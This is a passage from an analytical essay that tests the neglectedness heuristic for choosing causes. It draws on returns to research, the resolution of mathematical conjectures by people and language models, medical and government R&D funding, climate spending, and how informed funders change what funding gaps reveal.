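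With an exponent in that range, doubling cumulative effort makes software 2.3 to 3.7 times as efficient. Research still gets harder, since each doubling of efficiency takes 44–78% more effort than the last. But efficiency itself shows increasing returns to cumulative effort, as the number of transistors does.

An exponent above 1 matters especially here because AI systems can do some of the research themselves. If they did all of it, doubling their efficiency would let the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. With an exponent above 1, the extra research would make each doubling take less time than the one before, unless something else held progress back. The neglectedness formula treats effort as supplied by outside funders, so it wouldn't describe a field whose own results supplied most of the effort.

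Cunningham and colleagues estimate that self-sustaining acceleration hasn't started yet. By their rough calculation, it requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents and is rising. They also estimate that 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index, so their threshold implies an exponent of about 1, slightly below the other estimates.

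The true exponent could easily be above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold a year for training small models to 10-fold a year for all the software involved. If research effort triples each year, these rates imply exponents of 0.4 and 2.1, respectively. *GATE* allows for about a tenfold range in its equivalent of *β*.

The exponent also depends on which inputs are counted. Suppose efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles. Counting only researchers, the exponent is 1.6. But AI companies also run huge numbers of experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite the supply of chips growing 3.3-fold a year. If chips account for two-thirds of research spending and the computing power used for experiments grows at that rate, the exponent falls to 1.1, because part of the apparent return to researchers came from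 computing power. Chan and colleagues add that if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models get larger, software research couldn't set off an explosion in AI progress on its own.

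## What records of open problems and repeated attempts by AI systems show

Growth rates and counts of discoveries describe whole fields rather than individual problems. The history of a single problem barely tests the box model, but researchers can estimate the hazard rate by following many similar problems and recording what share of those still open are solved at each level of effort. Mathematics suits this best because conjectures are dated and it is clear when one has been solved.

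### How long conjectures stay open

In 2014, AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on the future of AI, looked up conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians posed and resolved them. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) gives the updated results. It calculates, for each age, what share of the conjectures still open at that age mathematicians then resolved, so unresolved conjectures count for every year they have stayed open. The share of conjectures still open declines with age in a curve close to an exponential with a half-life of 117 years. Mathematicians therefore resolve about 0.6% of open conjectures each year, however old the conjectures are.

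A constant yearly chance seems to mean that past effort makes no difference. But there are far more mathematicians now than in 1850, so a year contains more work. Let *h* be the yearly chance, and suppose that the yearly effort on a conjecture, *R*, grows at a rate *f*. Cumulative effort *z* is then about *R*/*f*, and

hazard rate at *z* = *h*/*R* = (*h*/*f*)/*z*

This is the Pareto hazard, *α*/*z*, with *α* = *h*/*f*. If effort grows by 3% a year, *α* is about 0.2. Effort then doubles every 23 years, and each doubling has about a 13% chance of resolving the conjecture, close to Kwa's baseline of 10%. A tenfold increase in effort has a 37% chance, a little above the 30% that Cotton-Barratt allows for problems of very uncertain difficulty.

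The formula counts work done before anyone posed the conjecture, which is reasonable if older mathematics supplied the tools. If only later work counts, the hazard has the gamma-mixture form instead and falls by only half over the first 33 years' worth of work at the starting pace.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, had earlier studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 resolved and 84 open. A 1% chance of being resolved each year fitted their data, which means a half-life of 69 years. The table shows what the two estimates imply.

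| Yearly growth in effort on each conjecture | Chance per doubling of effort, at 0.6% a year | Chance per doubling of effort, at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 13% |
| 3.5% | 11% | 18% |
| 3% | 13% | 21% |
| 2% | 19% | 29% |
| None | Past effort makes no difference | Past effort makes no difference |

Hisano and Sornette found that the number of conjectures on the list grew by about 2% a year, roughly as fast as the world's population, and the number of solutions by 3.5%, so 3% is a plausible guess for the growth of effort in mathematics as a whole. But the calculation depends on how fast effort on each conjecture grows. If mathematicians spread their time over a list that grows as fast as their number, effort per conjecture doesn't grow, so the bottom row applies and a donor has no reason to prefer a neglected conjecture.

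The dates are weak evidence about the shape of the prior. After dropping conjectures solved within 20 years, Hisano and Sornette tried four distributions and couldn't tell which fitted best. In their lognormal fit, the yearly chance of a solution halves between the ages of 20 and 200 years, from 1.2% to 0.6%. If yearly effort grows by 3% a year, it rises about 220-fold in that time, so the chance per unit of effort falls about 220-fold if the yearly chance is constant and about 440-fold if it follows the lognormal. Nearly all of the fall comes from the assumed growth in effort.

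Hisano and Sornette also used their estimate to forecast a 41% chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Their figure equals the chance that a problem posed in 1971 is solved within 53 years. But P versus NP was still open in 2012, and at 1% a year the chance of a solution in the next 12 years was only 11%. The forecast ignored the years the problem had already stayed open, which is the same mistake the students made when they left the letter's chance of being in the desk at 80%.

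Both samples contain only conjectures that people remember, and many are famous because they resisted proof. Bergal notes that people may also remember old conjectures better if someone has solved them. Hisano and Sornette suspect that the list leaves out many conjectures solved within a few years or decades. Adding those would raise the yearly chance of a solution for young conjectures but not for old ones, so returns would fall faster at first than *α*/*z* implies.

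### Repeated attempts by language models

Nobody recorded how much work mathematicians put into each conjecture. With language models, researchers can count every attempt. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed many attempts by Pythia, a family of small language models, at each of 128 competition problems. If a model has the same chance *p* of solving a problem on every independent attempt, then

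chance that all *k* attempts fail = (1 − *p*)^*k*

On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as this formula predicts. Averaged over all the problems, it fell much more slowly, as a power law.

The average chance of success on the unsolved problems falls with repeated attempts because the easy ones tend to be solved first. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt on half of the problems and a 0.1% chance on the rest. The first attempt at each problem solves about 5% of them. After 100 attempts, almost all the easy problems are solved, and the next attempt solves only about 0.1% of the remaining problems. The return on an attempt has fallen about 50-fold, although the model's chance on each problem never changed.

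Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1), the average failure rate after *k* attempts eventually falls in proportion to *k*^(−*b*). Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law requires this distribution of very hard problems. When failure follows this power law, the chance that the next attempt solves a remaining problem is *b*/*k*, the same law as for the conjectures, with *b* in place of *α*.

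A log-uniform spread of success rates gives a different curve. If the rates run from 1 in a million up to 1, each tenfold range contains the same number of problems. Well below a million attempts, each tenfold increase in attempts solves about another 17% of the original problems. Past a million, even the hardest problems are soon solved, because none has a success rate below 1 in a million. This is much like a box with an upper bound. The Pythia data fit a power-law tail, so they favour the Pareto form over the box, at least for this set of problems.

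Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that other sets might look different because people who design tests deliberately include a spread of difficulty, and because researchers take more interest in data that form a neat power law. The attempts also differ from research because the model starts afresh each time and so learns nothing from its failures.

### Little-studied conjectures

A closer test would use unsolved problems and let the solver build on its own work. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) ran language models on 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The best model tested on the full set resolved 30% with a limit of $50 per conjecture. The best result on a random subset of 100 was 44%, with a limit of $200 per conjecture.

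The share of conjectures resolved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, and hadn't clearly levelled off at $200. A log-uniform prior predicts a constant gain of this kind. On that trend, the next doubling of spending would resolve about 4.6% of the conjectures still open after $20 and 5.4% of those still open after $200, so tractability rises slowly as attempts fail, as in the box model.

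The fit is encouraging, but another language model chose the conjectures from a longer list for being non-trivial, not famous and suited to automated proof, so they weren't a random sample of mathematics. Some of their Lean versions may also contain errors, which probably makes those conjectures easier to resolve. The models were also told their budgets, so a run with a $20 limit might not match the first $20 of a run with a $200 limit.

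The same conjectures show that spending is a poor measure of how much people have explored. An earlier system, AlphaProof Nexus, had resolved 44 of the 492, or 9%, at a similar cost per solution. The trend above implies that spending would have to rise 100-fold to produce an improvement as large as the one from 9% to 30%. A donor who used spending on the earlier system to measure how much search had failed would be too pessimistic about the conjectures that system left open.

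### Famous problems

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, used much the same method on conjectures that mathematicians had studied far more. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were open in August 2026 and seemed especially difficult and interesting. Five models each made one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none.

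One of those four, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored the 44% on the little-studied conjectures, with a smaller budget. It resolved none of the Erdős problems, which would be unlikely if its true success rate on them were above about 4%, so its success rate on the little-studied conjectures is probably at least ten times as high. This is consistent with the heuristic that the next dollar solves more problems where people have tried less. It doesn't show that the dollar does more good, because Bloom picked Erdős problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a leading journal, and those solutions may be worth more.

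Some of the gap also comes from the Lean requirement. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof of an earlier Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used. Conjectures about integer sequences rarely need such results.

Adamczewski and Bloom then let Astra try many of the problems again, often with more money. The table gives the results over all attempts.

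| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Problem 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Problem 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Problem 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Problem 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None solved |

Difficulty clearly varies a great deal. If each of the 172 failed attempts had had even a 2% chance, at least one would probably have succeeded. But five solved problems are too few to distinguish a log-uniform prior from a Pareto prior, or from a belief that Astra can't solve most of the remaining problems.

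Within an attempt, the chance of success per dollar doesn't seem to be constant. All four proofs of problem 126 cost between $154 and $249, and a constant chance would have spread their costs far more widely. An attempt probably requires a minimum amount of work, including writing the Lean proof, before it can succeed. Ten attempts at $30 each would then be worth much less than one at $300, as with the tasks of known minimum cost discussed earlier.

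The first two solutions cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 each. All five cost over $220,000, so the other three averaged at least $67,000. This suggests diminishing returns but doesn't establish them, because the later attempts varied in budget and set-up, some repeated problems that Astra had already solved, and a few solutions more or less would change the result a lot. Astra had also disproved problem 1 in the original run, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that result because it had cost more than $300 at the model's actual prices.

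Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the set, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. At least 12 problems that none of Epoch AI's attempts had solved were therefore solved within about two months. The page doesn't record what outside solvers spent, so it can't be used to estimate the chance of a solution per dollar.

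At the historical rate of 1% a year, fewer than one of the 68 conjectures should have been solved in that time. The *α*/*z* law could still hold, with *α* = 0.2, if AI systems had raised total effort on these problems about fourfold. But we can't convert AI work into an equivalent amount of mathematicians' work without already knowing how productive each is, so the law could be made to fit almost any number of solutions.

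### When nobody has checked the answer

In all but one of these records, a person or a program can check whether an attempt solved the problem. Lean makes this check almost automatic, and the competition problems had known answers. Many problems that donors fund have no such test.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers and asked language models to resolve them in ordinary language. Each conjecture that the first model reported as unresolved went to a stronger model, and then to a third, along with the earlier attempts.

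| Pass | Conjectures tried | Resolutions proposed | Share | Median cost per conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 82 | 41% | $0.97 |
| Second | 118 | 26 | 22% | $0.41 |
| Third | 92 | 17 | 18% | $1.71 |

The share fell even though the models improved, which again suggests that the remaining problems were harder. But based on median costs, the chance of success per dollar rose slightly on the second pass and then fell about fivefold on the third, so the data don't follow a simple law.

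The larger difficulty is that no experts checked these proposed resolutions. Other copies of the same models reviewed them and accepted 84%. Some "counterexamples" were trivial cases that the mathematicians had almost certainly meant to exclude, such as a graph with a single point. About 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two passes were standard ones that a specialist would try first, while those from the third pass usually took more work. If weak answers come early and with little work, counting them as solutions makes returns seem to fall faster than they really do.

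Mathematicians can eventually correct such a count by reading the proofs. The wide spread of difficulty in mathematics makes a broad prior more believable for other research too. But the figure of 13% per doubling has no clear meaning for problems like describing human values, where people might not recognise a solution.

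## Crowded fields that kept paying off

Settling a mathematical conjecture is worth about as much after a century of work as on the day someone posed it. But in medicine or computing, progress can change how much the next discovery is worth. Critics of the heuristic point to heavily funded fields where more money still seems to do a lot of good.

*Neglectedness is overrated* makes the same point about political causes, citing the abolition of slavery, which broad coalitions won in the British Empire in 1833 and in the United States in the 1860s. A commenter replied that extra effort on a popular cause isn't necessarily wasted, but that people have to weigh it against what the same effort would do elsewhere. The history of abolition can't settle that comparison. The movement achieved an enormous amount, so its average return was high, but to estimate its marginal return, we would need to know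 how much sooner abolition came because of the last thousand people who joined.

Most published returns on research are also averages. Economists can convert them with an elasticity, which is the percentage by which output rises when spending rises by 1%:

marginal return = elasticity × average return

The next dollar does as much as the average dollar if the elasticity is 1, and a tenth as much if it is 0.1.

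### The average return on all research

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine that the United States stops all research and development for one year and then carries on as before. The country saves a year's research spending, about 2.7% of GDP. But it reaches every later level of productivity a year late, which leaves it 1.8% poorer from then on. At a discount rate of 5%, that permanent loss is worth 36% of one year's GDP, so

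average benefit per dollar = (1.8% ÷ 5%) ÷ 2.7% = about $13

They conservatively estimate a figure of about $5, after allowing for delays and the cost of the equipment needed to use new ideas.

The marginal return depends on the growth model. Jones and Summers get between $3.70 and $11.40, compared with the unadjusted average of $13.30. If each extra researcher adds as much as the last, their formula simplifies to

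marginal return ÷ average return = *r* / (*r* + *n*)

where *r* is the discount rate and *n* is the growth rate of research effort. An extra researcher brings later discoveries forward, but by less and less time as the number of researchers grows, as with the extra dollar for fusion. Jones and Summers set *n* at 2%, which makes the marginal return 71% of the average. With the 4.3% growth in research effort that Bloom and colleagues' data show, it is 54%.

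So the next dollar spent on research in general probably yields a large share of what the average dollar does. This doesn't help a donor choose between a crowded field and a neglected one, because the calculation treats all research as a single field. Jones and Summers leave open which kinds of research have the highest returns. Clancy adds in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that their method can't determine whether government-funded research does better or worse than average.

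The return can stay at $13 even as ideas get harder to find, because the ratio stays the same as long as the growth rate and research's share of GDP do. Each 1% of growth may take more researchers than the last, but it is also worth more because the economy is larger.

### What extra medical grants produced

In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) estimated a marginal return directly. They studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of research. Committees score the grant applications, and each institute funds them in order of score until its money runs out. Near the cut-off, whether an application gets funded is largely luck. If eight applications in one research area fall close to the line, the area would get about four grants on average. If it gets six, the two extra grants have little to do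 with how promising the area is.

Azoulay and colleagues calculated these windfalls for 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific approach and year, and counted the related patents that companies later filed. An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents, after allowing for any private research that the public money displaced. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 5.3. A simpler comparison that did not use the windfalls gave 3.6 patents.

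The average area received $40.6 million and had 24.8 related patents, or 6.1 per $10 million. The marginal figure of 2.7 is 44% of that, but this comparison overstates how much returns diminish, because companies would have filed some of the patents without any public research. If they would have filed half of them anyway, the average return on NIH money was about 3.1 patents per $10 million, close to the marginal figure.

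Among funded grants within 25 places of the cut-off, those with better scores didn't lead to noticeably more patents, so slightly larger budgets probably wouldn't have paid for much worse research. A very large increase might have, because other researchers found that scores predict results across the whole range of funded grants.

Azoulay and colleagues value the extra patents at up to $30 million for every $10 million of funding, based on what patents add to the market value of drug companies. Patients may gain more than that, or they may gain less because most patents never lead to a drug.

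This is good evidence that the next dollar can do a lot in a crowded field, but it barely tests the one-over-effort law. One year's grants to an area are a small part of all the work ever done in it, so the law also implies that each dollar granted that year does almost the same amount of good. A proper test would compare the effects of windfalls in areas with very different amounts of past effort, but Azoulay and colleagues estimate one effect for all areas together.

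### Swings in government research budgets

In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens studied the whole US economy. They examined the major changes since the Second World War in the research budgets of five federal agencies, including NASA, the NIH and the Department of Defense. Clancy puts the number of changes at 218. Fieldhouse and Mertens used historical records to separate changes that responded to the state of the economy from those that didn't, such as the expansion of space research during the Cold War.

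Their measure of effort is government R&D capital, the accumulated value of past research after depreciation. When a change in civilian research budgets raised this capital by 1%, business productivity was about 0.2% higher 8 to 15 years later. Some of the gain came from schools, roads and other public works that state and local governments built in the same period. Without these, the elasticity is about 0.11. Government R&D capital has averaged about 6% of GDP, so

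yearly return = elasticity × output ÷ R&D capital = 0.11 ÷ 0.06 = about 180%

Each extra dollar of research capital adds about $1.80 a year to output, a return of 180%, although 16% of the capital wears out each year. The more reliable estimates in *The Returns to Government R&D* run from 140% to 210%, while an earlier version of the paper gave 150–300%.

The equation has the same form as the three-factor framework. Output is the scale, the elasticity is the tractability, and one divided by R&D capital is the neglectedness. A 1% increase in R&D capital raises output by only about 0.1%, but output is about 17 times as large as R&D capital, so the return is high.

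Under the equation, the return would halve if the government doubled its R&D capital while the economy stayed the same size. Fieldhouse and Mertens also estimated the return assuming it doesn't depend on the existing amount of capital. The main results were 185% with the first method and 171% with the second. The high return is therefore fairly robust, but we can't use it to tell whether returns diminish, because the two assumptions give similar estimates.

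The type of research seems to matter more than the amount already spent. Civilian R&D capital has averaged 3.9% of GDP and defence R&D capital 2.7%, but only civilian research has a clear effect on productivity. The elasticities for defence range from −0.13 to 0.20, and none is distinguishable from zero. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest this may be because much military research is secret, or because its benefits take longer than 15 years to appear. Clancy also reviews a 2025 study of industries in many countries, in which Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen find that a lasting 1% increase in an industry's defence research raises that industry's productivity by 0.08%, though this may include the effect of civilian research that grew at the same time.

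A single average hides these differences. Jones and Summers's $13 per dollar is equivalent to a return of 67% a year. Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate that if civilian public research returns 171% and defence research nothing, private research must return about 56% for the average to be 67%. The calculation is rough because it mixes marginal and average returns.

Other recent work also finds large effects. Naked Capitalism's *Public Money, Private Innovation* (2025) presents research by Gazzani and colleagues on patents that the US government funded but private organisations own. These make up 2% of all patents but account for about 20% of medium-term fluctuations in productivity and GDP growth, though this figure doesn't measure the return per dollar. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* predicts that fully funding the research in the US CHIPS and Science Act would raise productivity by 0.2–0.4%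 after seven years or more. This prediction builds on Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates, so it isn't independent support for them.

### Chips, solar panels and AI software

None of these studies follows one field while its funding grows many times over, but industrial histories do. Three of the most successful examples are computer chips, solar panels and AI software. The table uses figures from the earlier discussion of growth economics. The solar figures are based on the assumption that panels become 20% cheaper with each doubling of total production. The AI figures are calculated backwards from the estimate that each 1% increase in cumulative effort makes software 1.2–1.9% more efficient.

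| Field | Increase in effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, since the early 1970s | 18-fold | About a million times as many transistors on a chip |
| AI software, 2019–2026 | Perhaps 30- to 235-fold | The performance of GPT-2 in a 700th of the training time |
| Solar panels, for each tenfold increase in production | 10-fold | About twice as many panels per dollar |

Spending and progress rose together in all three fields, which is the pattern the critics have in mind. But each additional unit of effort produced a smaller percentage gain as effort grew.

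These histories are weaker evidence than they seem, because people remember them for their success. Jones and Summers warn that case studies of technologies tend to leave out the failures. Success also attracts funding. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of Gleevec, a leukaemia drug whose success may have led governments and companies to spend more on the science behind it.

Still, few people would say the last decade of work on chips was wasted. If returns fall as one over effort, how could such a crowded field keep producing worthwhile results?

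### Benefits that grow with the field

The simplest explanation is that the benefits are very large. Suppose that *V* is the yearly value of what a technology does, so that a 1% improvement is worth 1% of *V*. With the production function from growth economics,

yearly benefit of the next unit of effort = *V* / (*βz*)

where *β* sets how quickly research gets harder. A field with 1,000 times the effort of another can match it if its *V* is 1,000 times as large. To keep paying equally well over time, its *V* has to grow as fast as *z*.

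Progress can itself make *V* grow, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Let *η* be the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%, and take total spending as a measure of *V*. If research lowers the price in proportion to *z*^(−1/*β*), spending grows as *z*^((*η* − 1)/*β*). This keeps up with *z* if

*η* = 1 + *β*

For chips, where *β* is 0.21, a 1% fall in the price of a transistor only has to raise the number sold by about 1.2%. That seems quite plausible, since cheap transistors have made new products possible. For AI software, the required rise is between 1.5% and 1.8%. For solar panels it is 4.1%, so lower prices alone probably couldn't keep the next panel's contribution to cutting costs as valuable as the last one's. Demand would also have to grow for other reasons, such as climate policy or rising incomes.

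This explanation helps most in fields where a little research brings a large improvement. It also works better for products than for cures, because a disease doesn't become more common when research on it makes progress.

### New tools

A new tool can make a field's remaining problems easier. Jones and Summers mention bacteria from the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park, which gave biologists a way to copy genes and so helped to create the biotechnology industry. If a tool makes every later dollar *m* times as productive, the field model gives

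effort that still counts = old spending / *m* + spending since the tool arrived

Suppose people spent $10 billion on a field before a new tool made their work 100 times as productive, and have spent $900 million since. The same early work would take only $100 million with the tool, so the field is only as crowded as if $1 billion had been spent. Returns still diminish, but the next dollar does about 11 times as much good as a donor would calculate from the full $10.9 billion.

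A good example is the mathematical conjectures that one AI system failed to solve and a later one solved at a similar cost. But a tool that helps every field equally, as computers might, lowers every field's old total by the same proportion, so the ratio between fields doesn't change at first. New tools also can't explain high returns across the whole economy unless they have kept research from getting harder, and Bloom and colleagues find that on average they haven't.

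### Spillovers

Research in one field can also help others. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that an extra $10 million for research on one disease leads to 1.4 more patents mainly about that disease and 2.2 mainly about others. They estimated the two figures separately, so the figures don't add up to the overall estimate of 2.7. A funder who counted only patents for the intended disease would need to multiply that count by about 2.6 to include the rest.

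This is a large correction to a cost-effectiveness estimate, but it is small compared with the funding gaps that the heuristic is about. If a crowded disease had spillovers of this size and a neglected one had none, a thousandfold advantage for the neglected disease would shrink to about 400-fold. In practice, research on the neglected disease probably has spillovers too. Basic research may be an exception, because its uses are hard to foresee. Jones and Summers note that satellite navigation depends on general relativity, which Einstein did not develop for that purpose.

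Of the four explanations, large benefits and growing demand can plausibly offset a 100-fold or greater increase in effort. A powerful enough tool can too, but only until people have put a lot of effort into using it. Measured spillovers are much too small to offset it alone.

### What would count against the heuristic

Defenders of the heuristic can accept everything above. The one-over-effort rule is for comparing problems with the same scale and tractability, so a crowded field with enormous benefits isn't a counterexample. If the second of the two diseases at the start killed 1,000 times as many people as the first, then under the framework the next dollar would be worth the same on either one.

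This defence is correct, but it could also excuse any result. If a crowded field does well, a defender can always conclude that its scale was larger than anybody thought. To avoid this, people have to measure scale before they look at the returns.

One kind of evidence against the heuristic would come from a single field whose funding rose at least tenfold for reasons unrelated to its prospects. If the next dollar still brought the same percentage improvement as before, and no new tool had arrived, returns wouldn't be falling in inverse proportion to effort. Fieldhouse and Mertens study funding changes that were also unrelated to prospects, but these are too small and too spread out to distinguish constant returns from diminishing ones.

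Researchers could also compare fields, sorting the NIH's windfalls by how much money each area had already received and adjusting for how many people have each disease. Under the simple rule, an area with ten times the past funding should yield a tenth as much per dollar. If crowded areas yielded just as much per dollar after the adjustment, their higher tractability would be offsetting their lower neglectedness.

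Competent funding might explain such a result. A competent funder moves money from areas where the next grant does little to areas where it does more, until the next grant does about as much everywhere. The one-over-effort law could still hold within each area, with returns diminishing logarithmically, but a donor couldn't use past funding to choose between areas the funder had already compared. The neglectedness heuristic would be useless for that choice, though it could still help a donor find causes that such funders ignore.

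### Marking climate change down for its spending

Climate change is the cause that critics most often defend against the heuristic. One critic complained on the EA Forum that 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem listed the US government's climate spending, about $8 billion a year, among the major arguments against working on it. The critic had also met many people in effective altruism who dismissed climate change simply because it was "not very neglected". The critic thought it would be strange for an entrepreneur to avoid an industry because a lot of money had just gone into it.

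The comparison with entrepreneurs is only partly fair. Investment in an industry can be a sign of growing demand, but it also brings competitors, which entrepreneurs worry about. A donor could likewise take government spending as some evidence that a problem is large or that people can make progress on it, and still expect that spending to have used up some of the best opportunities.

The critic is right that spending by itself isn't an argument against a cause, and few problems have the scale of climate change. If a profile includes spending in a neglectedness score and then lists it again as a drawback, readers may count it twice.

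It is also unclear which spending to count. The $8 billion covered one government's direct efforts. Investors put $386 billion into renewable energy in the first half of 2025, which is almost 100 times as much at a yearly rate. On 80,000 Hours' scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten, the choice between these figures changes the neglectedness score by about four points. Much of the larger sum pays for solar and wind farms that earn a profit, so it probably hasn't used up many of the opportunities for donors to fund research or lobby for better policy.

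Someone from 80,000 Hours replied that considerations like these probably narrow the gap between climate change and AI safety but don't reverse the order. They added that the organisation had always judged the two to be closer overall than a simple reading of the scores would suggest, and apologised for not making this clearer.

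## When other funders are informed or respond

A donor who uses the formulas above treats other people's spending only as a measure of how much work they have done, and assumes that nobody will change their plans because of the donor's gift. But other funders may have spent little on a problem because they looked into it and found it unpromising, and they may spend more or less on it once they see someone else funding it.

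### Funders who want the same things

Suppose the other funders value the two cures exactly as the donor does, understand both diseases well, and face logarithmic returns. If *S* is the scale of a problem and *k* its tractability, the next dollar does *Sk*/*z* of good. Like any competent funder, they move money to wherever the next dollar does most, until the return is the same everywhere. If *m* is that common return, then

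*z* = *Sk* / *m*

so the funders spend in proportion to scale times tractability. If they have spent $10 million on one disease and $10 billion on the other, scale times tractability must be a thousand times as high for the crowded disease, and the donor's next dollar does the same good on either. Neglectedness predicts nothing.

The Forum post *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* adds that neglect becomes a bad sign if the donor also considers causes that get no money, because well-informed funders leave a cause unfunded only if even its first dollar would do less than *m*. Exactly logarithmic returns rule out such causes, since the first dollar would do unlimited good. According to the post, this extreme case may be close to the truth for a choice between GiveWell's top charities, or between causes that effective altruists already rate highly.

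### How much a small budget reveals

Most funders only partly share a donor's values and have only some of the relevant information. Defenders of the heuristic can also point out that they use it to compare problems of similar scale and tractability, so it shouldn't matter if crowded causes tend to be more important. The post answers that two causes may look equally good to the donor but not to other funders, who may know something the donor doesn't.

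In its model, the return on the next dollar is

(*P* + *u*) / *r*

where *P* is scale times tractability as the donor sees it, *u* is the part the donor can't see, and *r* is what others spend. If their spending has nothing to do with *u*, the donor can replace *u* with its average of zero, which leaves *P*/*r*, the simple rule. But if other funders know something about *u*, they will have spent more where it is high. The donor should then expect *u* to be negative for a neglected cause and positive for a crowded one, so the return usually rises more slowly with neglectedness than the simple rule implies.

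How much more slowly the neglected cause's advantage grows with the gap in funding depends on why budgets differ. Suppose a set of causes all look equally good to the donor, and funders would spend in proportion to true merit (*Sk*) if not for accidents such as fashion. Let *ρ* be the share of the variation in budgets, on a logarithmic scale, that reflects differences in merit. If merit and accidents both follow bell curves on that scale, a cause with *N* times as much money has on average *N*^*ρ* times the merit, so the neglected cause's advantage is only *N*^(1 − *ρ*).

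| Share of the variation in budgets that reflects merit | Advantage of the neglected cause, if the other gets 1,000 times as much | The same, if the other gets 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 |
| A quarter | 178 | 9.5 |
| Half | 32 | 4.5 |
| Three-quarters | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

If half of the variation reflects merit, a thousandfold gap is still useful evidence. But a 20-fold gap, like the one between factory farming and climate change, shrinks to 4.5-fold, which a modest difference in tractability could easily cancel. Gaps shrink this way as long as the other funders know something the donor doesn't, even if they are no wiser than the donor.

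One commenter on the post thought that funders' budgets contain little information, because few organisations in effective altruism research causes in depth. A share price is low because many experts have examined the company, but a charity may be short of money because nobody has examined it. The post's author replied that many of the causes on 80,000 Hours' list, including climate change and nuclear security, are fairly mainstream, so plenty of smart people have thought about them. Both could be right about different causes. The commenter also wished that more grantmakers would publish lists of what they had considered and rejected, as GiveWell does. Such lists would help donors tell whether funders have rejected a cause or never considered it.

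If other funders are informed, crowded problems should be more tractable. The post observes that 80,000 Hours' solvability scores were instead nearly constant across problems, which makes neglected problems rank higher. It suggests assuming by default that neglected problems are less solvable, and revising that assumption for particular cases.

### Why others spend so little

A donor can do better by finding out why a cause gets so little money. Suppose it gets a tenth as much as another cause because other funders care a tenth as much about the people or animals it would help. The gap then doesn't reflect how well the money would work, so the donor can expect the full tenfold advantage. If half the variation in budgets reflects merit, the donor would need to see an unexplained 100-fold gap to expect the same advantage. After the donor allows for a difference in values, any remaining gap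 is weaker evidence than it was before, because a larger share of it probably comes from what the other funders know.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made the argument about values in 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014). He claims that a donor who cares *K* times as much about something as society does should expect *K* times the return from spending on it, other things being equal. In his model, society pursues every kind of spending until the last dollar buys equal value by its own standards. Suppose a donor cares ten times as much as society about animal suffering, and society values some basket of ordinary goods as much as preventing ten units of that suffering. The two then cost the same, but the donor values the basket only as much as preventing one unit, so spending the money on animals gives the donor ten times the value.

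This result doesn't depend on logarithmic returns. If other funders care a tenth as much about one of two otherwise identical causes, they spend a tenth as much on it when returns are logarithmic and a hundredth as much when returns follow a square root. They spend about a third as much when returns approach a ceiling with the shortfall proportional to 1/effort. In each case, the donor's next dollar does ten times as much good on the cause that the others undervalue. A donor who can measure how much other funders disagree with them about a cause's value should therefore rely on that more than on the gap in spending.

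It is difficult to measure how much society cares about a problem. Christiano suggests looking at the trade-offs people make in simple cases. For example, if a disaster would do $1 billion of damage and kill 1,000 people, we can look at what people pay elsewhere to protect property and save lives, and use that to estimate how much society would care about preventing the disaster.

People's values also differ widely, so *K* should compare the donor with the marginal funder, the person who cares least about the cause among those who still fund it. The marginal funder of animal charities probably cares much more about animals than the average person. A donor who cares ten times as much as the average person might care only twice as much as this funder, and should then expect only twice the usual return.

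Christiano's argument also applies only to opportunities that others almost fund, or fund in part. A project that nobody takes seriously could be worthless by anyone's standards. Another exception is a regulation whose costs and benefits cancel out by ordinary standards. In the simple model, nobody would pay to pass it, so a donor who valued its benefits more highly would seem to get an infinite return. In reality, other people with similar values have probably already pushed for it. 80,000 Hours said at the time that it wasn't sure how much weight to give the argument as a whole.

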